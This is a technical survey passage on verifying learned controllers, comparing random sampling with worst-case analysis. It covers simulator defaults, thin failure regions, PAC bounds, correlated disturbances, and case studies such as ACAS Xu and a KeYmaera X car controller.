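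Lagoa and Barmish give a weaker condition for distributions that treat all directions alike and whose density does not increase with distance from the centre. Among these, the uniform distribution gives the highest violation probability if the safe set is star-shaped, meaning that the straight line from any safe point to the centre is also safe. The disc with the unsafe centre does not meet this condition. It is an extreme case, because sampling uniformly by area gives the lowest violation probability in the class, 1%. Sampling uniformly by distance and direction gives 10%, and a distribution concentrated within 0.1 of the centre gives 100%.

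An analyst rarely knows the shape of a learned controller's safe set. Suppose a network steers a drone around an obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others. The drone may hit the obstacle from starting points in between, and if the nominal start is one of them, the theorem does not apply. The assumptions about the disturbances are also doubtful, because wind at one moment is usually related to wind at the next, and at many sites it blows mostly from one direction.

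Lagoa and Barmish describe a method that does not require a convex or star-shaped safe set. The analyst draws parameter values uniformly and, for each draw, uses a sound test to check every combination of values between the nominal and drawn values. Apart from sampling error, the share of draws that pass is a lower bound on the probability of acceptable performance for every distribution in the class. In an example with twelve uncertain parameters, the classical worst-case method guarantees stability only for deviations below 0.021. With deviations of up to 0.03, 99.936% of 100,000 draws passed.

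A neural-network verification tool could provide the sound test for a learned controller. The bound would be useful only if the tool succeeded on most of the boxes, and the disturbances would still have to be independent and symmetric.

### Probabilities that the simulator supplies

An analyst can also adopt a distribution without choosing it. Many models give no probabilities for some choices, such as how long a message takes to arrive or which of two processes runs first. A simulator must still pick an option each time, and how it picks becomes part of the sampling distribution.

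Some tools document which distribution they use for choices that the model leaves open. *Statistical Model Checking*, a page in the manual for the probabilistic verification tool PRISM, explains that the simulator resolves these choices uniformly at random and displays a warning. UPPAAL, a tool for systems with real-time constraints, draws delays from a uniform distribution if they have an upper limit and from an exponential distribution if they don't.

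Other defaults are harder to notice. The open-source simulator for SystemC, a modelling language for hardware and software, always runs the process that joined the queue first. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) gives an example with two processes in which only one of the two possible orders occurs. The simulator therefore gives an estimate of 0 for a probability that should be 0.5 according to the paper. The paper's solution is a scheduler that picks the next process at random.

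The value of 0.5 also depends on a convention. If one order gives 0 and an equal mixture of both orders gives 0.5, the other order must give 1. A finished system could use either order or any mixture of the two, so the true probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

Hartmanns and Timmer, in *On-the-fly Confluence Detection for Statistical Model Checking (extended version)*, state that simulation gives sound results only when the model is fully probabilistic. At each open choice during a run, their algorithm looks for an option the simulation can follow, ignoring the others, without changing the result. If it finds one, the simulation takes it; otherwise, the analysis fails. In their slides, Hartmanns and Timmer call the output of the usual method, choosing uniformly at random, "some value". Bohlender, Bruintjes and colleagues, in *A Review of Statistical Model Checking Pitfalls on Real-Time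 Stochastic Models*, collect examples of such problems from UPPAAL's simulator and from Modes, the tool Hartmanns and Timmer used.

Another solution is to sample whole strategies for the open choices. In *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), a random number selects a strategy, which stays fixed over many runs while the random events vary. Each strategy gets its own probability, so the analyst can look for the highest probability instead of averaging over all the strategies.

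The pilot's acceleration in the VerticalCAS benchmark is an open choice of this kind. A simulator that samples it uniformly would estimate the risk for a pilot who picks a random acceleration every second. Sampling the pilot's strategy instead would give separate estimates for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration and a pilot who always picks the most dangerous one.

### What would show that a distribution is adequate

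The most direct test uses real runs instead of simulated ones. If the analyst fixes R in advance and 59 independent real runs all stay inside it, the holdout formula gives ε = 0.05 with 95% confidence for the conditions of those runs, whatever the simulator assumed. The 60 later wave trials by Dietrich and colleagues would have been just enough if the vessel's path had stayed inside the predicted sets every time. Reaching ε = 0.001 at the same confidence would take about 3,000 real runs without a violation, which is often too many.

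With fewer real runs, the analyst can compare recorded disturbances with simulated ones. The comparison has to include whole sequences, since two distributions that agree at each step taken separately gave the example interval coverages of 99% and 34%. The analyst can then repeat the calculation with other distributions that fit the records about equally well, to check whether the claim holds under all of them.

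If the claim fails under some of the candidate distributions, more recorded starts may help identify the right one. In the disc example, about one in 100 recorded starts would be unsafe if the robots started uniformly by area, and about ten in 100 if they started uniformly by distance and direction. A hundred recorded starts would therefore usually be enough to decide between the two, although no number of simulated runs could.

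Records of past disturbances are less useful when an opponent chooses the disturbance, because the opponent can change tactics. The analyst can then treat that disturbance as a bounded set and keep probabilities for the rest. A controller still in training has no record. Huang and colleagues' method can cover such a controller in advance if its inputs stay within known limits and the analyst can bound the model error. Otherwise, the analyst needs new runs after each retraining, because the earlier runs came from a different closed loop.

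## Why small or thin unsafe regions can escape sampling

Even if the sampling distribution is right, so that simulated runs become unsafe as often as real ones, the samples may contain no unsafe run. Supporters of sampling can reply that a failure too rare to appear in a large sample is too rare to matter. Supporters of worst-case analysis object that a rare violation can still be large or harmful.

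### The probability of missing a region

If a random run is unsafe with probability p, then N independent runs are all safe with probability (1-p)ᴺ. For p = 10⁻⁵, the probability of seeing no unsafe run is about 90% with 10,000 runs, 37% with 100,000, and 5% with 300,000.

A miss of this kind is consistent with the PAC guarantee. After 10,000 runs without a violation, the holdout formula gives a bound of ε = 0.0021 at β = 10⁻⁹, about 200 times the true violation probability.

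The same formula appears in software testing. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines programs written by a language model to imitate an environment's rules and then checked by random play. If random play triggers some rule with probability r, then N rounds miss an error in that rule with probability (1-r)ᴺ. The paper attributes these misses to sampling itself, since an exhaustive check would find the error. It also mentions the usual remedy of shifting the sampling distribution towards the rare event, which requires some idea of where that event is.

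Repairing the failures found in testing can give a false sense of progress. Suppose a controller has 100 separate failure regions, each with probability 10⁻⁵. A test with 10,000 runs finds nine or ten of them on average. If engineers repair those without creating new ones and test again with fresh runs, they find about nine more, and about 82 remain.

A region can be this improbable without being tiny in any one direction. If the initial states fill a box with five coordinates, a smaller box one tenth as wide in each coordinate contains 10⁻⁵ of the volume. With only one coordinate, the unsafe region would have to be 10⁻⁵ of the full range. A thin region can extend across the whole box in four coordinates and still be improbable because it is extremely narrow in the fifth.

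### How large a violation can hide in a small probability

An analyst might try to rule out large violations by assuming that the system responds smoothly. Let h(x) be the amount by which a run from the initial state x exceeds the safety limit, so that positive values are violations, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of h. If h reaches 0.3 at some state, it must be positive at every state less than 0.3/L away. The violation probability is at least the total probability of those states, so a small violation probability limits how large h can be.

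Dietrich and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on the holdout method, worked out how weak this limit is. They draw x uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and consider a violation in the shape of a cone,

h(x) = H - L‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre of the ball. The cone has height H at the centre and falls away at the steepest rate that L allows, so h is positive only at distances below H/L. The volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the violating states make up a fraction (H/L)ᵈ of the whole ball. If this fraction equals ε, then

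H = Lε^(1/d).

A function with violation probability ε can therefore exceed the limit by Lε^(1/d). The table gives the height for L = 1.

| Dimension d | Height of the cone at ε = 0.01 | ε at which the height is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 12 | 0.68 | 10⁻¹² |

In one dimension, then, a small probability implies a small violation, provided L is moderate. In six dimensions, an unsafe region with a probability of only 1% can contain a violation of 0.46, which is large given that h can vary by at most 2 over the whole ball.

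A peak at the edge of the ball can be higher than the cone at the centre, because part of its base falls outside the ball. But it can never exceed 2Lε^(1/d), since the part of the ball within a distance s of any of its points contains a complete ball of radius s/2. An analyst who knows L can therefore turn a coverage claim into a bound on the violation. For d = 6 and ε = 0.01 that bound is 0.93L, which would rarely be useful.

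### The cost of removing the probability

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that keeping the violation below a height γ takes at least about (L/γ)ᵈ runs, because the holdout ε is inversely proportional to the number of clean runs. For L = 1, γ = 0.1 and d = 6, this is a million runs, or 20.7 million at β = 10⁻⁹.

Placing the runs on a regular grid removes both layers of probability, but the number of grid points still grows like (L/γ)ᵈ. Dietrich and colleagues cite a classical optimisation theorem showing that every method that learns about h only by evaluating it needs about that many evaluations in the worst case. This is because h can have a narrow, cone-shaped peak anywhere the method has not yet evaluated it, and evaluations elsewhere do not reveal the peak.

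They also object that an analyst who knows a Lipschitz constant can often compute a sound over-approximation anyway. This is persuasive when the constant comes from a calculation, because proving a value of L for a closed loop normally requires the equations of the dynamics and the weights of the network, which are also the inputs to a set-propagation tool. The tool can use them to analyze the network's internal structure, while the grid method reduces them to a single number. Liu and colleagues add that tight Lipschitz constants are rarely available for learned systems, and that estimates of L from samples are generally not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

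But L can also come from other sources. For example, the maker of a sealed device might guarantee how strongly its output can respond to its input without disclosing how it works. Set propagation is then impossible, and the grid is the only way to be certain. With two uncertain coordinates and L/γ = 10, the grid needs on the order of a hundred runs, which is manageable. The argument against removing the probability from the guarantee is therefore strong only in high dimensions.

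### Conditions that exclude thin regions

Liu and colleagues ask a related question about shape: how many runs does it take to recover the reachable set to within a Hausdorff distance r? Without further conditions no number is enough, because a part of the set that lies far from the rest can have an arbitrarily small probability. They impose three conditions on the problem:

1. The initial set has no spikes or thin edges. Every point of it, including those on the boundary, lies in some ball of radius r₀ that fits inside the set.
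2. The rate of change of the state has Lipschitz constant L. Two runs that start a distance s apart are then at most e^(LT)s apart after time T.
3. The sampling density is nowhere below a fraction ρ of the uniform density.

Each condition closes off one way for a region to be improbable. Take any reachable state y and the initial state that leads to it. By the second condition, every run that starts within e^(-LT)r of that initial state ends within r of y. By the first, a ball of half that radius lies inside the initial set (as long as r is not too large), and by the third, the samples reach it with a probability of at least

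ρ(r / (2e^(LT)R))ⁿ.

Here n is the number of state variables and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. An estimate that misses a whole neighbourhood of radius r therefore misses at least this much probability, so a coverage claim with a smaller ε would rule out such a miss.

The upper bound on the number of runs follows by covering the reachable set with balls of radius r/2 and asking that each contain a sample. With probability at least 1-β, every reachable state is within r of a sampled one if

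N ≥ (1/ρ)(4e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ × [ln((8e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ) + ln(1/β)].

The lower bound applies to every method that works from independent final states, however cleverly it processes them. If

N < ½(e^(LT)R/(2r))ⁿ × ln(1/(2β)),

then there is a system satisfying all three conditions on which the method's Hausdorff error exceeds r with probability greater than β.

For six state variables with LT = 1, R = 1, r = 0.1 and β = 0.05, e^(nLT) is about 403 and (R/r)ⁿ is one million. The lower bound is therefore (403 million / 128) × ln 10, or about 7.3 million runs. The upper bound, with uniform sampling, is about 5.8 × 10¹³ runs. That is about eight million times the lower bound, although both grow at the same rate as r shrinks, apart from a logarithm. The bounds show that some system requires millions of runs, but they don't settle whether any system requires trillions.

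### What the lower bound covers

To prove the lower bound, Liu and colleagues construct two systems that are hard to tell apart. In each, the initial states form a ball with a small hole, but the hole is in a different place. The flow enlarges distances by a factor of e^(LT), so a hole of radius 0.074 grows to a radius of 0.2 in the case above. A sample can distinguish the two systems only if it lands where the other system has its hole, which happens in about one run in 6.3 million.

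A method that ignores holes and returns the full ball contains the reachable set of both systems. Its Hausdorff error is too large, but it never labels a reachable state unreachable. The theorem therefore limits how accurately samples can recover a reachable set, but does not by itself limit how well an estimate built from them can contain it.

Unlike a hole, a small island in the initial set can cause sampling to miss reachable states. Suppose the initial set consists of a large part and a separate ball of radius 0.1, with R = 1 and six state variables as before. This set satisfies the first condition with r₀ = 0.1, and the small ball contains one millionth of the volume. A million uniformly sampled runs have a 37% chance of all missing the ball. If the runs that start there end far from the others, a region fitted to the samples will not contain them. In this example, the conditions exclude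 thin regions but still allow small ones.

The factor e^(nLT) is also a worst case, because it assumes that the system stretches distances at the maximum rate in every direction. A good controller usually brings nearby runs closer together. Liu and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed for a particular system depends on how much it expands volumes, which may be far less than the worst case. In the example loop, the factor of 0.9 per step shrinks differences in the initial state to about half a percent of their original size by step 50.

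They tested the third condition separately. In a linear system with two state variables, they drew initial states from a disc in three ways: uniformly, and with two densities that fall to zero at the edge. All three distributions give positive probability to every part of the disc, so the samples eventually fill in the reachable set. After a million runs, an estimator that fits a polynomial to the final states had average errors of 0.007, 0.06 and 0.18, respectively. With the last distribution, starts near the edge were so rare that even a million runs were not enough to estimate the boundary well.

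### Directed sampling in more dimensions

Liu and colleagues also simulated robot arms with two, three and four links (four, six and eight state variables). A hand-designed, deliberately weak controller tracked a reference motion for one second from uncertain initial angles and velocities. They estimated the reachable set as the convex hull of the final states, first with uniform samples and then with the adversarial algorithm of Lew and Pavone, which moves the samples towards the extremes.

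When they plotted the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the number of runs, N, the points fell roughly on straight lines. A slope of -0.28 means the error is proportional to N to the power -0.28. The last two columns convert the slopes into the factor by which N must grow to halve the error.

| State variables | Slope, uniform | Slope, adversarial | Factor, uniform | Factor, adversarial |
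|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | -0.28 | -0.35 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | -0.21 | -0.27 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | -0.17 | -0.22 | 65 | 23 |

Adversarial sampling makes the slope steeper in all three cases. The slope is an exponent, so Liu and colleagues understate the benefit when they say that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. Even with adversarial sampling, though, the slopes flatten as the number of state variables grows.

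Their lower bound does not cover adversarial sampling, because the theorem assumes independent runs and the algorithm uses the results of each batch to choose the next. The only evidence about directed sampling therefore comes from these three arms. The optimisation theorem that Dietrich and colleagues cite covers searches that learn from earlier evaluations, but it concerns the worst function with a given Lipschitz constant, and real controllers may be much easier to search. The analysis also leaves out disturbances, because its final state depends only on the initial state.

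### Why learned controllers can have thin failure regions

The peaks and islands so far have been constructed examples. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to expect something similar in ordinary learned controllers. Most neural controllers are continuous functions, so a small change in state produces only a small change in action. Suppose such a controller steers left around an obstacle when the car starts on the left of the road, and right when it starts on the right. As the starting position moves from left to right, the steering angle must pass through every value in between, so from some starting position the car drives straight into the obstacle.

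Zou and colleagues prove a general version with a topological argument. They consider a closed loop of initial states around the obstacle, all of which have to reach a goal region on one side of it. A continuous controller moves this loop through the state space without breaking it, so at least one run has to hit the obstacle, just as a rubber band around a post cannot come off sideways without passing through the post. If all the cars start on one side, a continuous controller can avoid a collision by always passing on the left, but some cars then take a needlessly long route, and training that rewards efficiency discourages this.

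Zou and colleagues evaluated the continuous controllers from a limited number of random starts during training, and the controllers seemed safe. In their simulations, the starts that led to failure spanned less than a centimetre. They also ran a mobile robot towards a square obstacle at 0.3 metres per second. It avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but collided when it started in the centre.

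On a road three metres wide, an unsafe strip three millimetres wide contains about one in a thousand uniformly sampled starts. A test with 100 starts has about a 90% chance of missing the strip, but one with 10,000 would almost certainly find it.

The strip becomes much thinner if the car has more time to move away from the centre. Suppose the controller doubles the car's distance from the centre line every second, and the obstacle blocks any car that reaches it within a metre of the line. With ten seconds to go, only starts within a millimetre of the line fail. With twenty seconds, only starts within a thousandth of a millimetre fail, and 10,000 uniform starts on a four-metre road all miss that strip with probability 99.5%. The car's distance from the line grows by the factor e^(LT), so the strip narrows by the same factor. Gusts would complicate this calculation, because they can push one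 car off the dividing line and another back onto it.

Zou and colleagues propose a controller that may jump from one action to another, which removes the forced collision. But abrupt changes can also create thin failure regions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another one. Once a second it picks one of five advisories, from a strong left turn to a strong right turn. In one collision they found, it switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, as the other aircraft passed directly behind. There, the angle in the network's input jumps from -π to π. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause.

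A network can also contain a thin region that nothing in the task requires. Suppose someone adds this term to the controller of the example loop:

A ReLU network can produce a large output over a very narrow range of inputs. For example, the function 4 × 10⁷ × [ReLU(x - a) - 2ReLU(x - a - 10⁻⁷) + ReLU(x - a - 2 × 10⁻⁷)], with a = 0.2, reaches 4 at x = a + 10⁻⁷ but is zero outside an interval of width 2 × 10⁻⁷. If outputs near 4 are unsafe, sampling misses them unless a sample falls inside that interval.

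The term is 0 everywhere except in a strip 2 × 10⁻⁷ wide, where it rises to 4 and falls back. A state near the middle of the strip jumps past 2, into the region defined as unsafe in the section on sound methods. With independent uniform disturbances, this happens in about five runs in a million, so there is a 95% chance that 10,000 runs all miss it. Set propagation cannot miss it, because any sound enclosure of the network's outputs over an interval containing the strip must include 4. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights of that size, but a person tampering with a controller could insert them in a minute.

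### Failures that large simulations missed

The best-documented comparison between formal search and random simulation comes from the same collision-avoidance system. Bak and Tran assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from the collisions, one second at a time, to see whether any could follow from a state in which the aircraft were still out of range. They rounded the network's inputs to a grid to make this feasible, then replayed each failure on the original system without rounding. The search usually found its first confirmed failure in less than a minute.

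For comparison, they ran 150 million random simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude and another 150 million with the altitudes converging. They drew the initial angles and speeds uniformly from the whole operating range, in which the system's own aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second.

| | Same altitude | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 150 million random runs | About 1,700 | About 7 |
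| Highest own speed in a random failure (feet per second) | 452 | 343 |
| Own speed in a failure that formal search found | 882 | 964 |

Simulation showed that the system was unsafe but missed the extent of the problem. An engineer with only the random results might have concluded that the system is safe above 500 feet per second, which the search disproves. For converging altitudes, a single batch of 1.5 million runs, the number engineers had used in an earlier evaluation of these networks, would have had a 93% chance of finding no failures. Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe for own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which no number of simulations could have done.

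A more recent case shows how hard it is to tell whether sampling missed an unsafe region because the region is thin or because the sampling distribution was poor. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) trained a small network to brake, coast or accelerate behind another car on a motorway. They used a theorem prover to derive conditions under which an action keeps the cars apart indefinitely. A second tool then searched the whole input space for states in which the network breaks those conditions.

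The network had no crashes in 1,000 simulations in which the car in front braked hard. The search took 1.9 hours and returned 11,059 regions of inputs with an unsafe action. Prebet and colleagues started a simulation from one representative state in each region, and 8,713 of these ended in a crash when the front car braked. The network could have avoided all but 40 of these crashes by braking, and those 40 were an artefact of the simulator's coarse time steps.

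A thousand runs without a crash are compatible with a crash probability of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence, so the runs may have missed the unsafe regions by chance. But the number of regions does not determine their total probability, and Prebet and colleagues mostly blame the sampling. They suspect that the simulator draws its initial states from a small part of what the specification allows. Consistent with this, an earlier network of theirs crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs once the front car braked hard, a manoeuvre that the standard simulator almost never produces. The unsafe region behind such a failure is not thin under a distribution that includes hard braking.

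Search methods without formal guarantees can also beat random sampling at finding failures. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) trained one learning system to find network conditions under which another performs badly. They looked for the largest performance gap between the controller and the best of several conventional methods, which filters out conditions so poor that no method could work. In one realistic scenario, a learned controller for internet traffic achieved 94% less throughput than a standard method. They argue that random sampling spends nearly all its runs on conditions that are either easy or hopeless for every controller. They study poor performance, which is a less serious failure than a collision.

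### When a rare failure is tolerable

Engineers routinely accept rare failures, and a violation probability of 10⁻⁵ per run may be reasonable. A drone that makes ten flights a day would have one such failure about every 27 years on average. If the consequence is a late parcel, proving that the failure cannot happen would not be worth the cost.

This defence needs evidence that the failure is rare. At 95% confidence, 10,000 clean runs only show that its probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁴, and a bound of 10⁻⁵ requires about 300,000 clean runs. The sampled conditions must also represent real ones, as *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) points out.

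The number of runs in service matters as much as the probability that each one fails. If ten thousand drones with the same controller make 100,000 flights a day, a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight produces one failure a day on average. These failures are also correlated, unlike those from worn bearings, because a learned controller fails in the same states on every drone. A depot whose launch pad lies in the failure region therefore has a failure with every launch. An opponent who discovers the region can also cause failures on purpose, and the region's probability under random sampling is then irrelevant to the risk.

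The cone of Dietrich and colleagues shows that an improbable violation is not necessarily slight. The analyst therefore has to judge severity separately, since a probability of 10⁻⁵ might be acceptable for a collision with a hedge but not with an airliner.

The relevant comparison for safety equipment is often with having none. Developers of collision-avoidance systems simulate many encounters and count the near-collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents a thousand and causes one does well on this measure, and it is hard to argue that aircraft should fly without it. Bak and Tran rightly object that the measure can hide failures like one they found, in which the system turned back an aircraft that was already moving clear of the intruder's path. Even if the totals justify using the system, a known failure should be repaired if possible.

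Repairing an unsafe network can take little work. Prebet and colleagues added a monitor to their first network that checks each action against the proved conditions and brakes if the action fails. The network had crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without the monitor. It did not crash with the monitor, and they can prove that it never will within the model. The unsafe regions are still in the network, but the monitor overrides it whenever the car enters one.

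## Why worst-case disturbance sequences can escape sampling

Even a controller without narrow failure regions can let the state drift too far if disturbances, such as wind gusts, keep pushing it in the same harmful direction. Each gust can be ordinary, but a long run of gusts in that direction is extremely improbable when each is sampled independently. Supporters of worst-case analysis regard such a run as a real danger, while supporters of sampling regard it as a coincidence that no physical mechanism makes likely.

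### How independent disturbances cancel

Without its controller, the example loop adds up its disturbances. If every disturbance is 0.1, the state after k steps is 0.1k. If the disturbances are instead independent and uniform between -0.1 and 0.1, each has a variance of 0.1²/3. The variances of independent quantities add, so the state after k steps has a standard deviation of 0.1√(k/3).

The worst case thus grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. At step 50 the worst case is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the worst case is about 12 standard deviations from 0. At step 200 they are 20 and 0.82, which puts the worst case about 24 standard deviations from 0.

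The controller reduces both numbers, because it removes a tenth of the state at every step. The final state is

x(50) = w(49) + 0.9w(48) + 0.81w(47) + ... + 0.9⁴⁹w(0).

The exact solution of the loop gave a worst case of 0.995. Squaring each weight gives a variance of (0.1²/3)(1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + ...), or about 0.0175. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.132, which puts the worst case about 7.5 standard deviations from the mean.

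The same calculation works for any loop that keeps a fraction a of its state at each step and has disturbances between -b and b. In the long run, its worst case is b/(1-a) and its standard deviation is b/√(3(1-a²)). Since 1-a² equals (1-a)(1+a), dividing the first by the second gives

√(3(1+a)/(1-a)).

The ratio of the worst-case deviation to the typical one is 3 for a = 0.5, about 7.5 for a = 0.9 and about 24 for a = 0.99. It does not depend on b, so weaker gusts do not reduce it. A controller that corrects errors quickly does reduce it, because only the last few disturbances then matter and fewer of them have to push in the same direction.

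More runs help very little. Under independent uniform draws, the most extreme of a thousand runs typically ends about 0.43 from 0, compared with about 0.59 for a million runs and about 0.68 for a billion.

The simulator's time step also affects how closely sampled runs approach the worst case. Suppose an engineer splits each step of the example loop into ten shorter ones, draws a fresh disturbance for each, and scales the bound so that the worst case stays at 0.995. The standard deviation still falls from 0.132 to 0.042, because ten times as many draws now partly cancel. In *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, Lew and colleagues warn of this effect for continuous-time disturbances, where a finer time step gives random sampling more quantities to cover and increases its error.

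### Four distributions within the same bounds

Suppose the example loop is unsafe above 0.7. The probability of ending there depends mainly on how the disturbances at different steps are related:

| Disturbances between -0.1 and 0.1 | Standard deviation of the final state | Probability of ending above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One uniform draw, held for all 50 steps | 0.57 | 15% |
| A new uniform draw every ten steps | 0.40 | 2.9% |
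| Independent draws of -0.1 or 0.1 | 0.23 | About 0.1% (normal approximation) |
| Independent uniform draws | 0.13 | Below 10⁻⁷ (normal approximation) |

If the disturbance keeps the same value c throughout, the final state is 9.95c, so c has to exceed 0.0704, as 15% of the values between -0.1 and 0.1 do. The normal approximations replace the sum of many independent disturbances with a bell curve of the same spread. They overstate both probabilities because a bell curve, unlike the sum, has no upper limit. More exact calculations give about 0.05% when each disturbance is drawn from the two extremes and less than 10⁻⁹ when it is drawn uniformly.

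In 1,500 runs, an analyst would see about 220 unsafe endings with the held value and about 43 with a new draw every ten steps. With independent draws from the two extremes, the expected number is below one. With independent uniform draws, the analyst would almost certainly see none and might conclude that the region above 0.7 is unreachable.

Lew and Pavone suggest making random samples more extreme by drawing disturbances from a beta distribution with most of its probability near the two bounds. In the limit, each disturbance is independently either -0.1 or 0.1. This increases the spread by a factor of √3 compared with uniform draws, but about half of the disturbances still push in the wrong direction. Drawing a new value only every ten steps and holding it in between has more effect, even though most of the values are less extreme, because consecutive disturbances are then usually the same.

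### What the class of signals leaves out

The analyst has to decide which disturbance signals are possible before assigning any probabilities. In the quadrotor test in their 2025 paper on the holdout method, Dietrich and colleagues allow only signals that stay constant throughout each five-second run. The two signals are the thrust, which can accelerate a level quadrotor up or down by at most 0.95 metres per second squared, and the desired tilt.

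This choice excludes some simple manoeuvres. Suppose the quadrotor stays level and ends the run with no vertical speed. With constant thrust, it can climb at most 2.5 metres, because its vertical speed starts at no more than 1 metre per second and falls steadily to zero. But with full thrust for the first half of the run and minimum thrust for the second, it can climb about 6 metres from rest. No run with constant thrust ends in that state, so more samples would not reveal it.

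A narrow class is correct if the physical quantity is constant. Lew and Pavone give the example x(k+1) = θx(k), where the state starts at 1 and θ is either 1 or 2. If θ is a fixed property of the system, such as a mass, the state after two steps is 1 or 4. An analysis that lets θ change between steps adds the state 2, which the system can never reach.

Tests of learned controllers often use a few standard signal shapes. *Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* (2026) describes 100 simulations that all used the same combination of sine and cosine terms as the disturbance, with a random amplitude and frequency for each run. The learned controller tracked its target well on average. But each disturbance depended on only two random numbers, and an average can hide a run in which the frequency caused poor tracking.

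*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a learned controller against more disturbance shapes: constant forces of 0.5 and 1 newton, periodic forces at one and two cycles per second, and random impulses of 1 and 2 newtons. In all six tests, the average time between control updates stayed at about 0.30 seconds and the safety backup never intervened. These results are encouraging, but a loop that tolerates these six disturbances can still be vulnerable to one with different timing.

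A loop with two coordinates shows how much the rhythm of a disturbance can matter. Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, scales it by 0.9, and then adds a disturbance between -0.1 and 0.1 to the first coordinate. The table gives the first coordinate at step 50 for four signals, each timed to push it as far as that kind of signal can.

| Disturbance signal | First coordinate at step 50 |
|---|---|
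| Changes sign at every step | 0.05 |
| Constant | 0.07 |
| Sine wave that repeats every eight steps | 0.53 |
| Changes sign every four steps, always at full strength | 0.62 |

The control loop oscillates with a period of eight steps, so a disturbance with the same period reinforces its motion in every cycle. Testing only the constant and the rapidly alternating disturbance would underestimate the worst case by a factor of about nine.

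### Why full-strength disturbances are often the worst

In a linear loop, the final state is a weighted sum of the disturbances, so it is largest when each disturbance is at its upper limit if its weight is positive and at its lower limit if its weight is negative. All the weights in the running example are positive, so the worst sequence is 0.1 at every step. In the rotating loop, the signs of the weights follow the rotation, so the worst disturbance changes sign every four steps.

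Fifty-one simulations are enough to find the worst sequence for the example loop. One has no disturbance, and each of the other 50 has a single disturbance of 0.1 at a different step. The change in the final state from the undisturbed run gives the weight for that step, and the signs of the weights give the worst sequence.

In a nonlinear loop, the effect of a disturbance depends on where earlier disturbances have taken the state, so an analyst cannot measure the weights one at a time. The method of Lew and colleagues described earlier handles this case by searching over directions instead of disturbance signals. It relies on the Pontryagin maximum principle, a result from optimal control theory. The second vector in their simulation, called the adjoint, plays the role of the weights. Because the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly, the most effective disturbance at each moment lies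 on the boundary of the disturbance set.

The adjoint follows its own differential equation, so its initial value determines the whole run, including every disturbance. Multiplying the adjoint by a positive number does not change the resulting disturbances, so only its initial direction matters.

For a system with two state variables, that direction is a single angle. The principle gives only necessary conditions, so some directions lead to runs that are not extreme. These runs do no harm, because they are still possible and the full set of runs includes the extreme ones.

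The search still takes a lot of computation in high dimensions because the number of directions needed to cover a sphere grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The strongest push also may not lie on the boundary of the disturbance set if the disturbance enters the dynamics nonlinearly. For example, if the disturbance is the wind's angle and the sideways force is proportional to the sine of twice that angle, the strongest push comes at 45 degrees rather than at the limits of -90 and 90 degrees.

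### Experiments with random and optimized disturbances

Lew and colleagues tested their method on a neural controller for a system with two state variables. They simulated 1,000 directions spaced evenly around a circle and took the convex hull of the resulting states. They then simulated 100,000 runs with a fresh uniform disturbance at each time step, and every run stayed inside the hull. Estimating the hull from random runs gave an error orders of magnitude larger than their method did.

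The 100,000 runs are weaker evidence for the theorem than they appear, because most random runs end too far inside the hull to show whether it is slightly too small. The error comparison also relies on the theorem, since its reference was the hull from 10,000 directions. But each of those directions gives a possible run, so the experiment directly shows that random sampling missed a large part of the set of states the disturbances could produce.

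*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) reports a larger gap between random and optimized changes to the inputs of neural networks that predict conditions in a nuclear plant. The optimized changes were found with differential evolution, a search that repeatedly combines and improves candidate inputs. The random changes stayed within the same bounds and altered the same number of inputs, with 50 trials for each sample.

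| Network | Inputs changed | Successful random attacks | Successful optimized attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 3 | 1.0% | 94.5% |
| NOMAD | 10 | 1.6% | 62.3% |

These networks predict a plant's behaviour rather than control it, and each attack changes the inputs only once. The experiment therefore does not measure how disturbances build up in a closed loop. It does show that, even with only three inputs, a search can easily find a harmful combination that is hard to find by chance.

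*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for learned controllers that guide several agents as they collect data from sensors. Noise changed the agents' reported positions and the communication rates at every step. It was drawn from a uniform distribution in one set of tests and generated by trained adversarial models in the other. This design tests the controllers against persistent, purposeful errors, but a trained adversary may not have learned to do the most harm possible.

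Many evaluations use random disturbances alone. In *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025), learned quadrotor controllers flew 500 simulated episodes in random wind. One reported measure was an average "H∞ norm", calculated from the ratio of the controller's cost to the disturbance's energy. In control theory, the H∞ norm is the largest amplification any disturbance can cause, so an average over random winds can greatly underestimate it. If the cost in the example loop is the square of the state, the ratio approaches 100 over a long run with a steady disturbance, but is about 5.3 with independent random draws.

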